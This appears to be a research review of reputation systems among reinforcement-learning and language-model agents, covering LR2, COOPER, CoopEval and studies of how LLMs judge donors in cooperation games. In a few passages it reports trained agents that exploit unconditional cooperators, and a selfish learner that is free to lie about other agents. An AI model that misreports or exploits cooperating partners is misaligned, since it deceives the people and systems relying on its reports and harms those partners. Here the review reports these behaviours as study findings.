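In both studies, a designer had to choose a norm and often plant some agents. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from RepuNet's, let the agents learn how to rate each other. Their method, LR2, places 400 agents on a grid, where each plays the prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours. One neural network chooses the agent's move and another rates its neighbours between 0 and 1. An agent's reputation is a running average of the ratings it receives. The rating network learns to steer the neighbours' behaviour to the rater's advantage. It is also penalised for disagreeing with other raters, and a small penalty worked best.

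LR2 also multiplies part of an agent's payoff by its reputation. Suppose half of the payoff depends on reputation, mutual cooperation earns 1, and exploiting a cooperator earns 1.3. A defector whose reputation has dropped to zero keeps only 0.65. A cooperator with a reputation of 0.75, a typical value in these experiments, keeps 0.875. The cooperator now earns more, even though no neighbour has withheld cooperation from the defector.

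An ablation shows how much this multiplication contributed. In it, agents still learned to rate each other and could see the ratings, but the ratings no longer affected the reward.

| Version | Mild dilemma | Strong dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| No reputations | 0% | 0% |
| Reputations visible, payoff unchanged | 95% | 0% |
| Full LR2 | 100% | 98% |

An agent that exploited a cooperator earned 1.1 in the mild dilemma and 1.3 in the strong one, while the exploited agent lost 0.1 and 0.3 respectively. Ratings that the agents learned for themselves were nearly enough for cooperation in the mild dilemma. In the strong dilemma, cooperation depended entirely on the altered reward, which works like a fine imposed by the designer.

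### COOPER: learning the norm from payoffs alone

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, went further and dropped that reward as well. In their method, COOPER, each agent keeps a private score between −1 and 1 for every other agent, and the scores have no meaning at the start. In each round, an agent goes through the following steps:

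1. It combines its own scores with those that its neighbours in a social network share with it.
2. It meets a randomly chosen partner and picks a move based on the scores.
3. It revises its score for that partner in light of their last two encounters.

Each step has its own neural network, and the payoffs train all three together. When a move brings a higher return than expected, training adjusts the network that chose it and, through that network, the two that produced the score. The scoring rule therefore shifts towards whatever helps the agent choose more profitable moves. When Song and colleagues placed an agent in a population with an existing norm, they added a term that pulled its scores towards the average of its neighbours' scores. They left this term out when all agents learned from scratch.

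Most experiments had ten agents playing a donation game in which the donor gave up 0.3 and the recipient gained 0.5. This is a much harder dilemma than the one in the 2021 study, where the recipient gained five times what the donor gave up. Any two agents could meet, and the social network was used only for gossip. It was fully connected, small-world (mostly local links with a few shortcuts) or scale-free (a few hubs with many links). The coin game took place on a five-by-five grid, where either of two agents could collect a coin for 1 point. If the coin was the other agent's colour, that agent lost 2 points.

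In the tests with existing norms, one COOPER agent joined nine agents with fixed rules. Some populations played tit for tat but defected against anyone with a low score. COOPER learned to cooperate with them and keep its score high. In another population, agents cooperated only with those whose score was above 0.5, so on their own they never cooperated. COOPER cooperated until its score passed the threshold, and the others then cooperated with it. When COOPER occupied a hub of a scale-free network, the favourable scores it gave the others spread by gossip until they cooperated with each other too. COOPER earned more than agents trained with PPO (a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm without a reputation module), LR2, or the methods of Smit and Santos and of Anastassacos and colleagues.

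Learning from scratch was harder. In this setting, Song and colleagues compared COOPER only with PPO and LR2. They left out the two older methods because those need a norm or fixed agents to begin with. COOPER agents cooperated more than PPO or LR2 agents. One weakness of LR2 is that it multiplies losses as well as gains by reputation, so an exploited cooperator loses more with a good reputation than with a bad one. Cooperation in the coin game improved only moderately. In the donation game on scale-free networks, cooperation varied widely with the set-up.

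| Set-up of the donation game | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| 10 agents, all scores start at 0 | 73% |
| 30 agents | 40% |
| 60 agents | 34% |
| 10 agents, all scores start at −1 | 56% |
| 10 agents, random initial scores | 48% |
| 10 agents, all scores start at 1 | 38% |

The larger groups trained for the same number of steps as the smaller ones, so they might have improved with more training. Song and colleagues suspect that gossip also takes longer to reach everyone in a larger network. It is harder to explain why changing the scores' starting value cut cooperation by up to half, since the scores supposedly have no meaning until the agents give them one.

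### What the learned scores meant

In the fully connected network, COOPER agents learned a kind of turn-taking rather than learning to give cooperators high scores. In Song and colleagues' summary of the rule for two agents, an agent cooperates if its partner's score is above −0.3 and defects if it is below −0.6. After cooperating with a partner, it lowers that partner's score by about 1, and after defecting, it raises the score by about 1. Both scores start at 0, so both agents cooperate and the scores fall to −1. Both agents then defect, which brings the scores back to 0, so the pair cooperates every other round.

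Song and colleagues describe this rule as an equilibrium, but their check covers only a single deviation. An agent that defects when both should cooperate earns 0.5, then loses 0.3 in the next round when it cooperates and its partner defects. Its total is 0.2, the same as if it had followed the rule.

An agent can gain from a longer deviation, so the summarised rule is not an equilibrium in the two-agent case. Under the rule, an agent changes its partner's score according to its own last move, whatever the partner did. A partner that always defects against such an agent earns 0.5 in every other round, compared with 0.2 for following the rule. Gossip might reduce the defector's advantage in a larger group, but Song and colleagues don't test this.

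Agents with few links in the scale-free network looked even easier to exploit. They always cooperated except after mutual cooperation, when they cooperated only some of the time. A partner that had just exploited one of them could therefore expect it to cooperate in the next encounter. COOPER shows that agents can develop a shared use of scores from payoffs alone, and it achieves more cooperation than PPO. But the scores they developed were not reputations for good conduct, and they probably would not restrain an exploiter.

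### When nobody reacts to a bad name

Two papers from 2026 also report that reputation promotes cooperation among Q-learners on a grid, but neither model makes agents lose partners or help because of their reputation. In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let reputation determine how often an agent makes a random move. With a baseline rate of 2 per cent and reputation's influence at its strongest setting, an agent whose reputation is 50 points below its neighbours' average, on a scale from 0 to 100, moves at random about 12 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.3 per cent for an agent 50 points above the average.

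Agents with good reputations are mostly cooperators, so they rarely defect by accident and their neighbourhoods stay cooperative. Agents with bad reputations try out cooperation more often. The learners observed only their own last move, so they couldn't have refused a partner because of its bad reputation. The main simulations also rewarded agents directly for having a good reputation, which made up 60 per cent of the reward. When Li and colleagues removed this part of the reward, exploration still had an effect in the same direction, because it changed how the agents learned without penalising them.

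In *Emergence of cooperation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead let reputation change what an agent learns from. An agent's reward is a mixture of its own payoff and the average payoff of its four neighbours, and the better the neighbours' reputations, the more their payoffs count. Let r be the weight on the neighbours' payoffs, and let mutual cooperation be worth 1, so that the benefit b equals 1 + c. Cooperating lowers an agent's own average payoff by c and raises that of its neighbours by (1 + c)/4. It therefore increases the reward if

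r × (1 + c)/4 > (1 − r) × c, or r > 4c/(1 + 5c).

The neighbours' average reputation, on a scale from 0 to 1, has to exceed 0.4 when c = 0.2 and about 0.55 when c = 0.45. In the simulations, populations could reach full cooperation up to c = 0.42, but cooperation collapsed abruptly slightly above that. Near the transition, populations with identical settings could end up mostly cooperating or entirely defecting, depending on their random starting conditions.

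Zhao and colleagues stress that reputation works here as information and leaves the game's payoffs unchanged. That is true of the game, but the learners maximise a reward that includes other agents' payoffs, so they are partly altruistic by design in a neighbourhood with a good reputation. An agent's own bad reputation isn't part of its reward. The mechanism may be useful to someone who controls how every agent in a system learns, but it offers little protection against an agent built by someone else, because that agent needn't explore less or count its neighbours' payoffs when reputations are good.

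### Learners that might have beaten the norm

None of these studies trained an agent specifically to defeat a norm. Bad conduct came from ordinary self-interest, random exploration and occasional errors. Some results still bear on the question. In one COOPER experiment, the COOPER agent cooperated slightly less with two agents that always cooperated and ignored reputations than with the other seven. Song and colleagues interpret this as mild exploitation, limited because gossip about constant defection would have hurt the agent's standing with everyone else. In a preliminary experiment, cooperation among ten agents fell from 73 to 47 per cent when they could manipulate the scores they shared.

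Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *The Reciprocity Gradient*. They placed a single selfish learner in a population that followed either simple standing or stern judging. As a donor, the learner chose how much to give. As a recipient, it chose what to report about the donor, and could lie whenever that would increase its reward. Ordinary learning methods do badly at this task, because an act affects the learner's reward only after others have judged it, passed on the judgement and changed how they treat the learner. LR2 and three standard algorithms ended up making the same choice in every situation.

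Lin and colleagues' method builds a model of the other agents from their public behaviour and uses it to calculate how a small change in a gift or a report would eventually affect the learner's own reward. With this method, the learner reached 99 per cent of the reference value for full cooperation. A capable selfish agent, free to cheat and misreport, apparently did best by following the norm most of the time.

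This is encouraging, but Lin and colleagues chose these norms because they were already known from evolutionary theory to be stable against deviators. A harder test would use a weaker rule, such as image scoring or COOPER's turn-taking. In addition, the other agents followed fixed rules, and the learner had no accomplice to vouch for it.

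## Do language-model agents cooperate more when they see each other's record?

Unlike the reinforcement learners in the previous section, language-model agents can act on a partner's record from the first encounter. Two sets of experiments tested whether this leads to cooperation. In both, agents saw a partner's earlier actions and had to judge them without a score or a fixed assessment norm.

### A donor game over ten generations

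Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each run had 12 agents using the same model, and each started with 10 units of a resource. In every round, half of the agents were donors. Each donor could give any amount of its resource to a recipient, which received twice that amount. Donors and recipients then swapped roles. A game lasted 12 rounds, but the agents did not know this. No two agents met twice, so no agent could repay a gift directly.

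Before the game, each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy, which the program repeated in the prompt whenever it was that agent's turn to donate. The prompt also included a short record of what share of its resources the recipient had donated in the previous round, what share the recipient's partner in that round had donated one round earlier, and what share that agent's own partner had donated the round before that. The donor therefore saw one decision by the recipient and up to two by other agents.

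After the game, the six agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then modified those strategies to write their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs. The models never changed, so only the written strategies could evolve.

Vallinder and Hughes measured cooperation by the agents' average resources at the end of the game. This measure exaggerates differences in the share donated because gifts double and the gains accumulate. Under the game's rules, the final average is 10 units if nobody donates, about 37 if all agents always donate 20 per cent, 394 if they donate half, 5,400 if they donate 80 per cent and 30,720 if they donate everything. In a shorter version of the paper, published in 2025, the charts end at 6,000 units for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 600 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 40 for GPT-4o, although the shares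 donated differed much less.

Only Claude's populations became more cooperative on average. Cooperation declined in all five GPT-4o runs, and in several Gemini runs it rose for a while before crashing. In each model's best run, the average donation rose by 4.35 per cent per generation for Claude and 1.23 per cent for Gemini, and fell by 1.65 per cent for GPT-4o.

Even Claude failed in two of five runs, so Vallinder and Hughes overstate its cooperation when they call it reliable. In the three successful runs, first-generation agents donated 50, 53 and 54 per cent on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that populations starting below some threshold end in mutual defection. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but one is plausible because a good record is worth little unless enough other agents reward it.

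### What the evolved strategies rewarded

Vallinder and Hughes print the strategy of a randomly selected Claude agent from the tenth generation. It starts by donating 62 per cent. After that, it takes a weighted average of the three donations in the record, with a weight of 76 per cent on the recipient's own donation, 19 per cent on the next and 5 per cent on the last. It then adds 19 percentage points and keeps the result between 28 and 89 per cent. (It also contains a few smaller adjustments, one of them for the final rounds, which the agent had no way of recognising.)

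If everyone followed this rule, agents would usually gain by donating. An agent that donates one more unit gets back about 0.76 × 2 = 1.52 units in the next round, provided the next donor is as rich as the agent was. But because of the upper limit, once everyone donates 89 per cent, an agent can cut its own donation to 64 per cent and still receive the maximum (0.76 × 64 + 0.24 × 89 + 19 = 89).

Unlike simple standing and stern judging, the rule also penalises an agent for refusing to donate to a bad one. An agent that gives little to an ungenerous recipient is penalised for both its own small donation and the recipient's.

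Information about third parties still seems to have helped. When Vallinder and Hughes cut the record to the recipient's own last donation, cooperation increased less among Claude agents and no longer emerged among Gemini agents. They suggest that the longer record either allows more complex norms or shows how generous the population is. The printed strategy fits the second explanation better, but it comes from only one agent.

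These tests shortened the record but did not remove it, so they can't show how much the agents would have donated without any record, or how much of Claude's progress came from copying successful strategies.

### Costly punishment

In another version, donors could also punish recipients by spending some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Compared with the version without punishment, Claude populations ended up richer on average, Gemini populations much poorer, and GPT-4o populations about the same. Gemini agents punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65 per cent and Claude agents in 0.06 per cent.

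Each generation played the game twice, so a run contained 1,440 encounters. Punishment in 0.06 per cent of encounters over five runs amounts to about four punishments. If the option to punish helped Claude's agents, it did so almost entirely as a threat. Their results also varied so much from run to run that chance may explain part of the improvement.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a similar failure in a public goods game, in which each player can contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. When human players could pay to punish each other, contributions in the final round rose by about 12 tokens. Among model agents, they fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, because the agents tended to punish those who contributed more. People sometimes do this in revenge for earlier punishment, but the models that did it most were already doing it in the first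 round, before anyone had been punished.

### CoopEval: records against other mechanisms

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, added the missing comparison with agents that had no record. They also let different models play each other. Their six agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o. They played four social dilemmas:

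- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Each player gets 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A player that exploits a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets 0.
- **Public goods game.** Each of three players can keep a point or contribute it. The contributions grow by half and all three share them equally, so a contributed point returns only half a point to the contributor.
- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that many points. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets 2 points more than that number and the other gets 2 points less than it. Each player wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives rational players down to 2.
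- **Trust game.** An investor decides whether to hand over more money, while a trustee decides whether to share the returns.

In the two versions with records, agents met new partners every round. With the *simple record*, an agent saw what its partner had done in the last three rounds. The *extended record* also showed what that partner's earlier partners had done before meeting it, what those agents' own partners had done, and so on within the same three rounds. The prompt put the chance of another round at 80 per cent, but Tewolde and colleagues ran every game for 15 rounds and gave later rounds less weight in the average, which avoids the noise of games ending at random.

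The experiments compared showing agents each other's records with three alternatives. In *repeated play*, agents kept the same partners and saw the last three rounds with them. A *mediator* is a program that moves on behalf of every player that delegates to it. For example, it might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does, so that a player who delegates can't be exploited by one who doesn't. A *contract* specifies payments between players for each action. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a contract that makes defectors pay the other player 2 points makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and then voted on them.

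The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The columns for single games show the reported payoffs converted to this scale.

| Mechanism | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Simple record | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
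| Extended record | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Without any mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games. Seeing each other's records made agents cooperate more, but less than any of the other mechanisms did, and it had no effect in the traveller's dilemma.

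More than half of the improvement came from the trust game, where the average payoff is a poor measure of good conduct. If the investor hands over the money, the two players earn 20 points between them, whether or not the trustee shares the returns. If the investor refuses, they earn 8 in total. The average payoff therefore measures how often investors trusted, not whether trustees shared. Investors would probably have stopped investing if most trustees had kept everything, so some sharing is likely. But without the trust game, the average is only 0.21 with a simple record and 0.16 with an extended one, compared with 0.06 without any mechanism and 0.49 with repeated play.

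### The theorem and its weaker version for simple records

The weak results are surprising because, in theory, all of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers some outcome of a game to one of its equilibria, the players can obtain the payoffs of that outcome under contracts, mediators, repeated play or extended records. The last two require a high enough chance of another round.

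The equilibria discussed so far are Nash equilibria. The theorem guarantees a *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, in which following the strategy remains each player's best choice at every point, even after someone has deviated from it. The threats that deter players from deviating are therefore credible, because players would want to carry them out.

For extended records, the proof uses a form of standing. All agents start with a good label, and an agent gets a permanent bad label if it fails to cooperate in a round where all its partners are good. Agents cooperate when all their partners are good and otherwise defect, which does not change their label. But working out a partner's label requires its complete history, the histories of everyone it has met, and so on back to the first round.

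A simple record doesn't show whether a partner's earlier defection was justified, so Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result for simple records. The strategy of cooperating only if the records an agent sees contain nothing but mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, but it may not be subgame perfect.

In this repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects first loses more than it gains on average. It gains 1 point immediately, then loses 1 point in each of at least the next three rounds, while the defection remains visible. Those rounds take place with probabilities of 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512, so the expected loss is at least 1.95 points.

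This equilibrium is fragile, however. An agent that cooperates with a defector also gets a round in its record that wasn't mutual cooperation, so its next partner defects against it, which spoils that partner's record too. A single defection can spread through the population this way. The weaker result is also the only one that applies to the experiment's versions of repeated play and extended records, because agents there saw three rounds instead of the complete history.

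Even the full theorem doesn't rule out universal defection, which remains an equilibrium under all the mechanisms.

### Why the agents fell short

Weak incentives don't explain why records made no difference in the traveller's dilemma. By the same calculation as above, an agent in that game gains 1 point by undercutting a partner that names 5, and then loses at least 5.9. In the trust game, a trustee that keeps everything gains 10 points and then loses at least 11.7. Cooperation should therefore have been easier to sustain in the traveller's dilemma than in the trust game.

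A more likely reason is that many agents never started to cooperate. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all models except the two versions of Gemini free-rode or undercut their partners 50 to 100 per cent of the time in the first round with records. The strategies in the proofs work only if everyone cooperates from the start, so after such a first round, agents following them would mostly have defected for the rest of the game.

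The agents also had no way to agree on what a record meant, which Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* was one reason for the poor results. Tewolde adds that a history has to be interpreted, whereas contracts spell out the new incentives. When another model classified the agents' written reasoning, uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies appeared in 58 per cent of decisions with records, more than under any other mechanism, and reciprocity did not appear as a reason.

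*CoopEval*'s comparison is somewhat biased against records, because agents with mediators or contracts could propose arrangements and vote on them before playing, while agents with records had no such chance to settle on a norm. Tewolde therefore warns that the paper compares particular implementations and that others could produce a different ranking.

### Did more information and a longer future do harm?

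Oddly, agents tended to cooperate more when they saw fewer past rounds or when further rounds were less likely. Tewolde and colleagues tested this only in the prisoner's dilemma, changing one setting of the main experiment at a time.

| Setting | Simple record | Extended record |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (3 rounds visible, 80% chance of another) | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 2 rounds visible | 0.49 | 0.54 |
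| 4 rounds visible | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 70% chance of another round | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 90% chance of another round | 0.32 | 0.41 |

A lower chance of future rounds should weaken the incentive to protect one's record, yet scores rose as the chance fell. The rise was consistent only for simple records, and part of it may come from how Tewolde and colleagues calculated the average, which weighted each round by the probability of reaching it. The first round therefore makes up about 30 per cent of the score when the chance of another round is 70 per cent, but at most 13 per cent when the chance is 90 per cent. If agents cooperate more at the start than later, the score rises as the chance falls, even if the agents ignore the stated chance.

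Tewolde and colleagues found that agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history yet. This may reflect trust declining over time more than how agents respond to a good record, because partners had no history only in the first round. By later rounds, an agent had often seen defections in its own games, and a partner that had just cooperated might have defected the round before. The agents' response to bad conduct was clearer, as they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had just defected.

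Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models handle long histories badly, and cite *The Memory Curse* (2026) in support. This could explain both why seeing fewer past rounds might help and why scores were lower with extended records. The effect of the chance of future rounds on the score can't explain the possible benefit of seeing fewer past rounds. When designing their experiment, Vallinder and Hughes similarly had the impression that the models they tried could not use a full history, so they kept the record to three short sentences. Information about third parties seemed to help in that form, whereas *CoopEval* presented it as a nested list of matches, moves and payoffs.

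Still, the evidence that extended records do harm is mixed. In the main experiment, scores were lower with extended records than with simple ones in all four games, but the difference was by far the largest in the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, results were better with extended records in two of the five settings in the table.

### How far the results carry

Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination only three times. They collected more than 50,000 decisions, but they caution that results for individual combinations may not be statistically significant, and they rely on averages. The large gap between records and contracts is more trustworthy than small differences between settings or models.

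The prompts instructed every agent to maximise its own points. This setup can test whether a record restrains a selfish agent, but it doesn't show how agents with other instructions would behave. The agents also had to play whomever they met. Agents in RepuNet could cut links and cooperated far more in the prisoner's dilemma, but the two designs differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to partner choice.

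Tewolde and colleagues also did not test records in the simulation where the alternatives did best, in which models that earned more became more common. Average payoffs rose to 0.99 or more under repeated play, mediators and contracts, but fell to 0.02 without any mechanism. The simulation requires a table of how each model does against every other model. No such table exists for records, because an agent's payoff depends on everyone its partners have met. In the donor game, the closest substitute, selection increased average cooperation for only one of three models.

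Newer work gives little reason to expect different models to respond to records in the same way. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models across 38 games and finds that cooperation differs between providers and between generations of models. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner than with changing ones. Most of the small open models tested either cooperated a lot in both cases or cooperated more when partners changed. The models in *CoopEval* were closer to the human pattern.

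Agents may also recognise good partners without behaving better themselves. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026), agents from four model families formed groups through a network. The process reliably identified cooperators but did little to reinforce cooperation.

There seem to be no direct replications of the record experiments with newer models, and no versions of *CoopEval* with a built-in shared norm, which Tewolde and colleagues leave to future work. Agents could also share their judgements along with the facts, as they do through public gossip in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026). Either approach has to account for the standards models already apply when judging a donor, which *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) set out to measure.

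## What do language models count as good conduct?

A record lists what an agent did, but someone still has to decide whether it acted well. In *CoopEval*, longer records did not increase cooperation, perhaps because the agents had no agreed way of reading them. Refusals are the hardest acts to judge. If a judge marks an agent down for refusing to help an exploiter, selfish agents will help to protect their own ratings, and the exploiter will keep its partners. Anyone who uses a language model to rate agents therefore needs to know what standard it applies.

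### A refuses B, who has exploited C

Suppose B has accepted help from others but refuses to help C, who has a good reputation. In the next round, A is B's donor and refuses to help. D then meets A, and E meets D. A, D and E all see the current labels, help agents labelled good and refuse agents labelled bad.

| Encounter | Image scoring | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| B refuses C | B becomes bad | B becomes bad |
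| A refuses B | A becomes bad | A stays good |
| D meets A | D refuses and becomes bad | D helps and stays good |
| E meets D | E refuses and becomes bad | E helps and stays good |

Under image scoring, B's one bad act also leaves A and D without help, even though they refused only agents with bad labels. Under stern judging, only B and C go without help.

As the first section explained, a selfish A helps B under image scoring, so B goes unpunished. Under stern judging, A does better by refusing. With b = 3 and c = 1, and counting only A's turn as donor and its next turn as recipient, A earns 3 by refusing and loses 1 by helping.

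### How 21 models judged a donor

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, by Pires, Samson and colleagues, tested 21 models released up to early 2025. A typical prompt introduced a donor and a recipient, told the model that it had earlier thought the recipient good or bad, and described the donor helping or not helping. The model had to call the donor "good" or "bad". Pires and colleagues varied the wording, the names and the kind of help to produce 43,200 prompts, split equally among the four combinations of act (helping or not helping) and recipient (good or bad).

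The table shows how often seven of the models called the donor good.

| Model | Helps good | Refuses good | Helps bad | Refuses bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0% | 96% | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 15% | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 100% | 69% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 3% | 84% | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2% | 27% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 0% | 46% | 1% |
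| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 85% | 100% | 84% |

The models largely agreed about how donors should treat good recipients. Only Llama 2 7B, which approved of nearly everything, usually accepted a refusal to help one. The models disagreed about bad recipients, with 11 of the 21 more often calling a donor bad than good for refusing to help one.

Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing, which excuses refusing to help a bad agent but also approves of helping one. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Gemma 2 27B leaned towards *shunning*, a norm under which a donor who meets a bad recipient gets a bad reputation whether or not it helps.

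In most model families, newer and larger versions moved from image scoring towards simple standing. Part of this shift may be general leniency. GPT-4o accepted refusals to help bad recipients more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo did (69 against 31 per cent), but it also accepted more refusals to help good ones (20 against 3 per cent). DeepSeek R1 distinguished the two cases much better.

The condition from the first section gives a rough estimate of how these verdicts would affect A's payoff. With b = 3, w = 0.8 and q = 0.9, a bad label lowers an agent's payoff by 2.16 on average. Refusing B saves 1, so A does better by refusing unless that makes a bad label at least 46 percentage points more likely than helping B would. The difference is 82 points with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, so A would lose 0.77 by refusing, and 31 points with GPT-4o, so A would gain 0.33. By this estimate, refusing an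 exploiter would lower A's payoff under 12 of the 21 models, though four models are so close to the threshold that slightly different values of b or q would change the count.

The verdicts also varied with the details of the prompt. Models were almost 40 per cent less likely to accept a donor's refusal to help a bad recipient when the prompt named a concrete need and spelled out the costs and benefits than when it described the request vaguely. Changing the gender or apparent region of the names shifted average verdicts by up to nearly 10 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to give a verdict, mostly when the donor had refused to help. Pires and colleagues left those replies out, so these two models' figures for donors' refusals cover only the cases they judged.

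The prompts also never included the reason the recipient was bad. A model told that B has just exploited C might accept A's refusal more readily than one told only that it had previously judged B to be bad.

### From verdicts to cooperation

Pires and colleagues estimated the long-term effect of such verdicts with an evolutionary model of 100 people playing the donation game. Each person always helps, never helps, or helps only those with a good reputation, and tends to copy strategies that earn more. Everyone asks the same language model to judge donors and adopts its verdict. In the main comparison of norms, the benefit of helping was five times the cost, errors occurred 1 per cent of the time, and everyone shared the same opinion of each person.

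Under these conditions, people helped in about 96 per cent of encounters under stern judging, 75 per cent under simple standing, 51 per cent under image scoring and 24 per cent under shunning. The image scoring figure is close to the one in Roberts's simulation. Most of the language models' norms produced between 50 and 75 per cent cooperation, and Llama 3.3 70B's norm produced the most.

The ranking changed when people did not share their opinions. Cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's norm fell almost to zero, while cooperation under Claude 3.5 Haiku's held at a moderate level. Under stern judging, observers who disagree about B also disagree about A, whereas under image scoring B's reputation doesn't matter. Consulting the same language model doesn't prevent these disagreements, because each person uses their own opinion of B when asking about A.

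A designer who wants a model to apply stern judging would therefore also have to make sure that all observers use the same reputations, which a central system can do. Agents that keep private notes on each other may be better off with a simpler standard.

### Asking for a different standard

Adding instructions to the prompt could shift the verdicts, though often in an unhelpful direction. Pires and colleagues tested four instructions, one at a time, on four models. They asked the model what it would have done in the donor's place (*empathising*), what would happen if everyone judged as it did (*universalisation*), or whether its verdict clearly rewarded cooperation and discouraged a lack of it (*signalling*). In the fourth instruction, *motivation*, they told the model that its verdict could influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. The table shows how often each model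 then approved of refusing a bad recipient.

| Instruction | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Phi-4 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 53% | 1% | 21% |
| Empathising | 68% | 84% | 0% | 14% |
| Universalisation | 43% | 47% | 0% | 15% |
| Signalling | 30% | 37% | 0% | 15% |
| Motivation | 44% | 48% | 0% | 15% |

When told to maximise cooperation, the models became less tolerant of refusals to help, even those that punish exploiters. Gemini 1.5 Pro also approved of helping a bad recipient more often, in 87 per cent of cases, up from 62. Both changes bring it closer to image scoring. In the evolutionary model, image scoring does worse than stern judging or simple standing when reputations are public, so the instruction may well reduce cooperation. The instruction would make more sense where opinions stay private.

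Universalisation had the most extreme effect, making Llama 3.1 8B call nearly every donor bad, even those who had helped a good recipient. Anyone who adds a well-meant sentence to a rating prompt should therefore check how the model rates all four combinations of act and recipient.

### Groups of three

In a group, A may be unable to punish B without also hurting others. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a three-player public goods game like the one in *CoopEval*, but varies how much the pot grows. An observer then judges each player by its action, its previous reputation and the reputations of the other two.

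Wei and colleagues first worked out which norms should sustain cooperation by checking all 262,144 combinations of a norm and a strategy, allowing for occasional errors. When the pot grew by 10 per cent, just 128 cooperative combinations were stable. Under all of them, players should contribute if both others are good, and a good player should withhold its contribution if exactly one of the others is bad. Wei and colleagues summarise this rule as "all good, help; one bad, halt" and call it necessary for cooperation. But when the pot doubled, another 528 combinations were stable without it, though they were less cooperative.

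Groups with one bad player matter most because free riders are rare in a cooperative population, so a free rider is usually the only bad member of its group. If the others keep contributing, the free rider profits and free riding spreads. Groups with two bad players seldom form, so a norm's rule for them has little effect.

Too little forgiveness can also do damage. Twelve of the 128 combinations made it very hard for players labelled bad to regain a good reputation. If observers mistakenly labelled players bad far more often than good, a population that started with too few good reputations could end up with almost none.

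Wei and colleagues then asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge actions in late 2025, with 50 runs for each situation. They called the actions X and Y in the prompts to avoid loaded words, and described X as accepting a personal burden for a shared outcome. In the basic prompt, they told the models to consider how an action treats players with different reputations. Even so, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every situation, which is close to image scoring.

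Two longer prompts partly changed this. One described what the most successful norms for two players have in common, including that a good agent may refuse a bad one. The other stated the aim of sustaining cooperation and deterring free riders, and added that withholding can be an acceptable sanction. With either prompt, the models approved less often of contributing alongside bad players and more often of withholding from them. The change was largest when both other players were bad. When only one was bad, the models approved of withholding less than half the time, so they remained lenient in the situation that matters most for stability. The pattern was similar when the prompts used the words "cooperate" and "defect".

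A possible reason is that all three players share the pot, so withholding a contribution hurts the innocent third player exactly as much as the bad one. Many people might also hesitate to approve of withholding in that case.

The prompt that named free riders seems to have worked better than the motivation prompt of Pires and colleagues, which mentioned only cooperation. But the free-rider prompt also stated that sanctions can be acceptable, so its effect may be stronger evidence that models can follow a hint than that they can work out a good norm from its purpose. The two studies also used different models and games.

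### Would the models act on these verdicts?

In both studies, the models judged short descriptions and had nothing at stake. Pires and colleagues' cooperation rates come from simulated people who obey a model's verdicts, so the claim that exploiters would prosper among language-model agents with the same standards is an inference.

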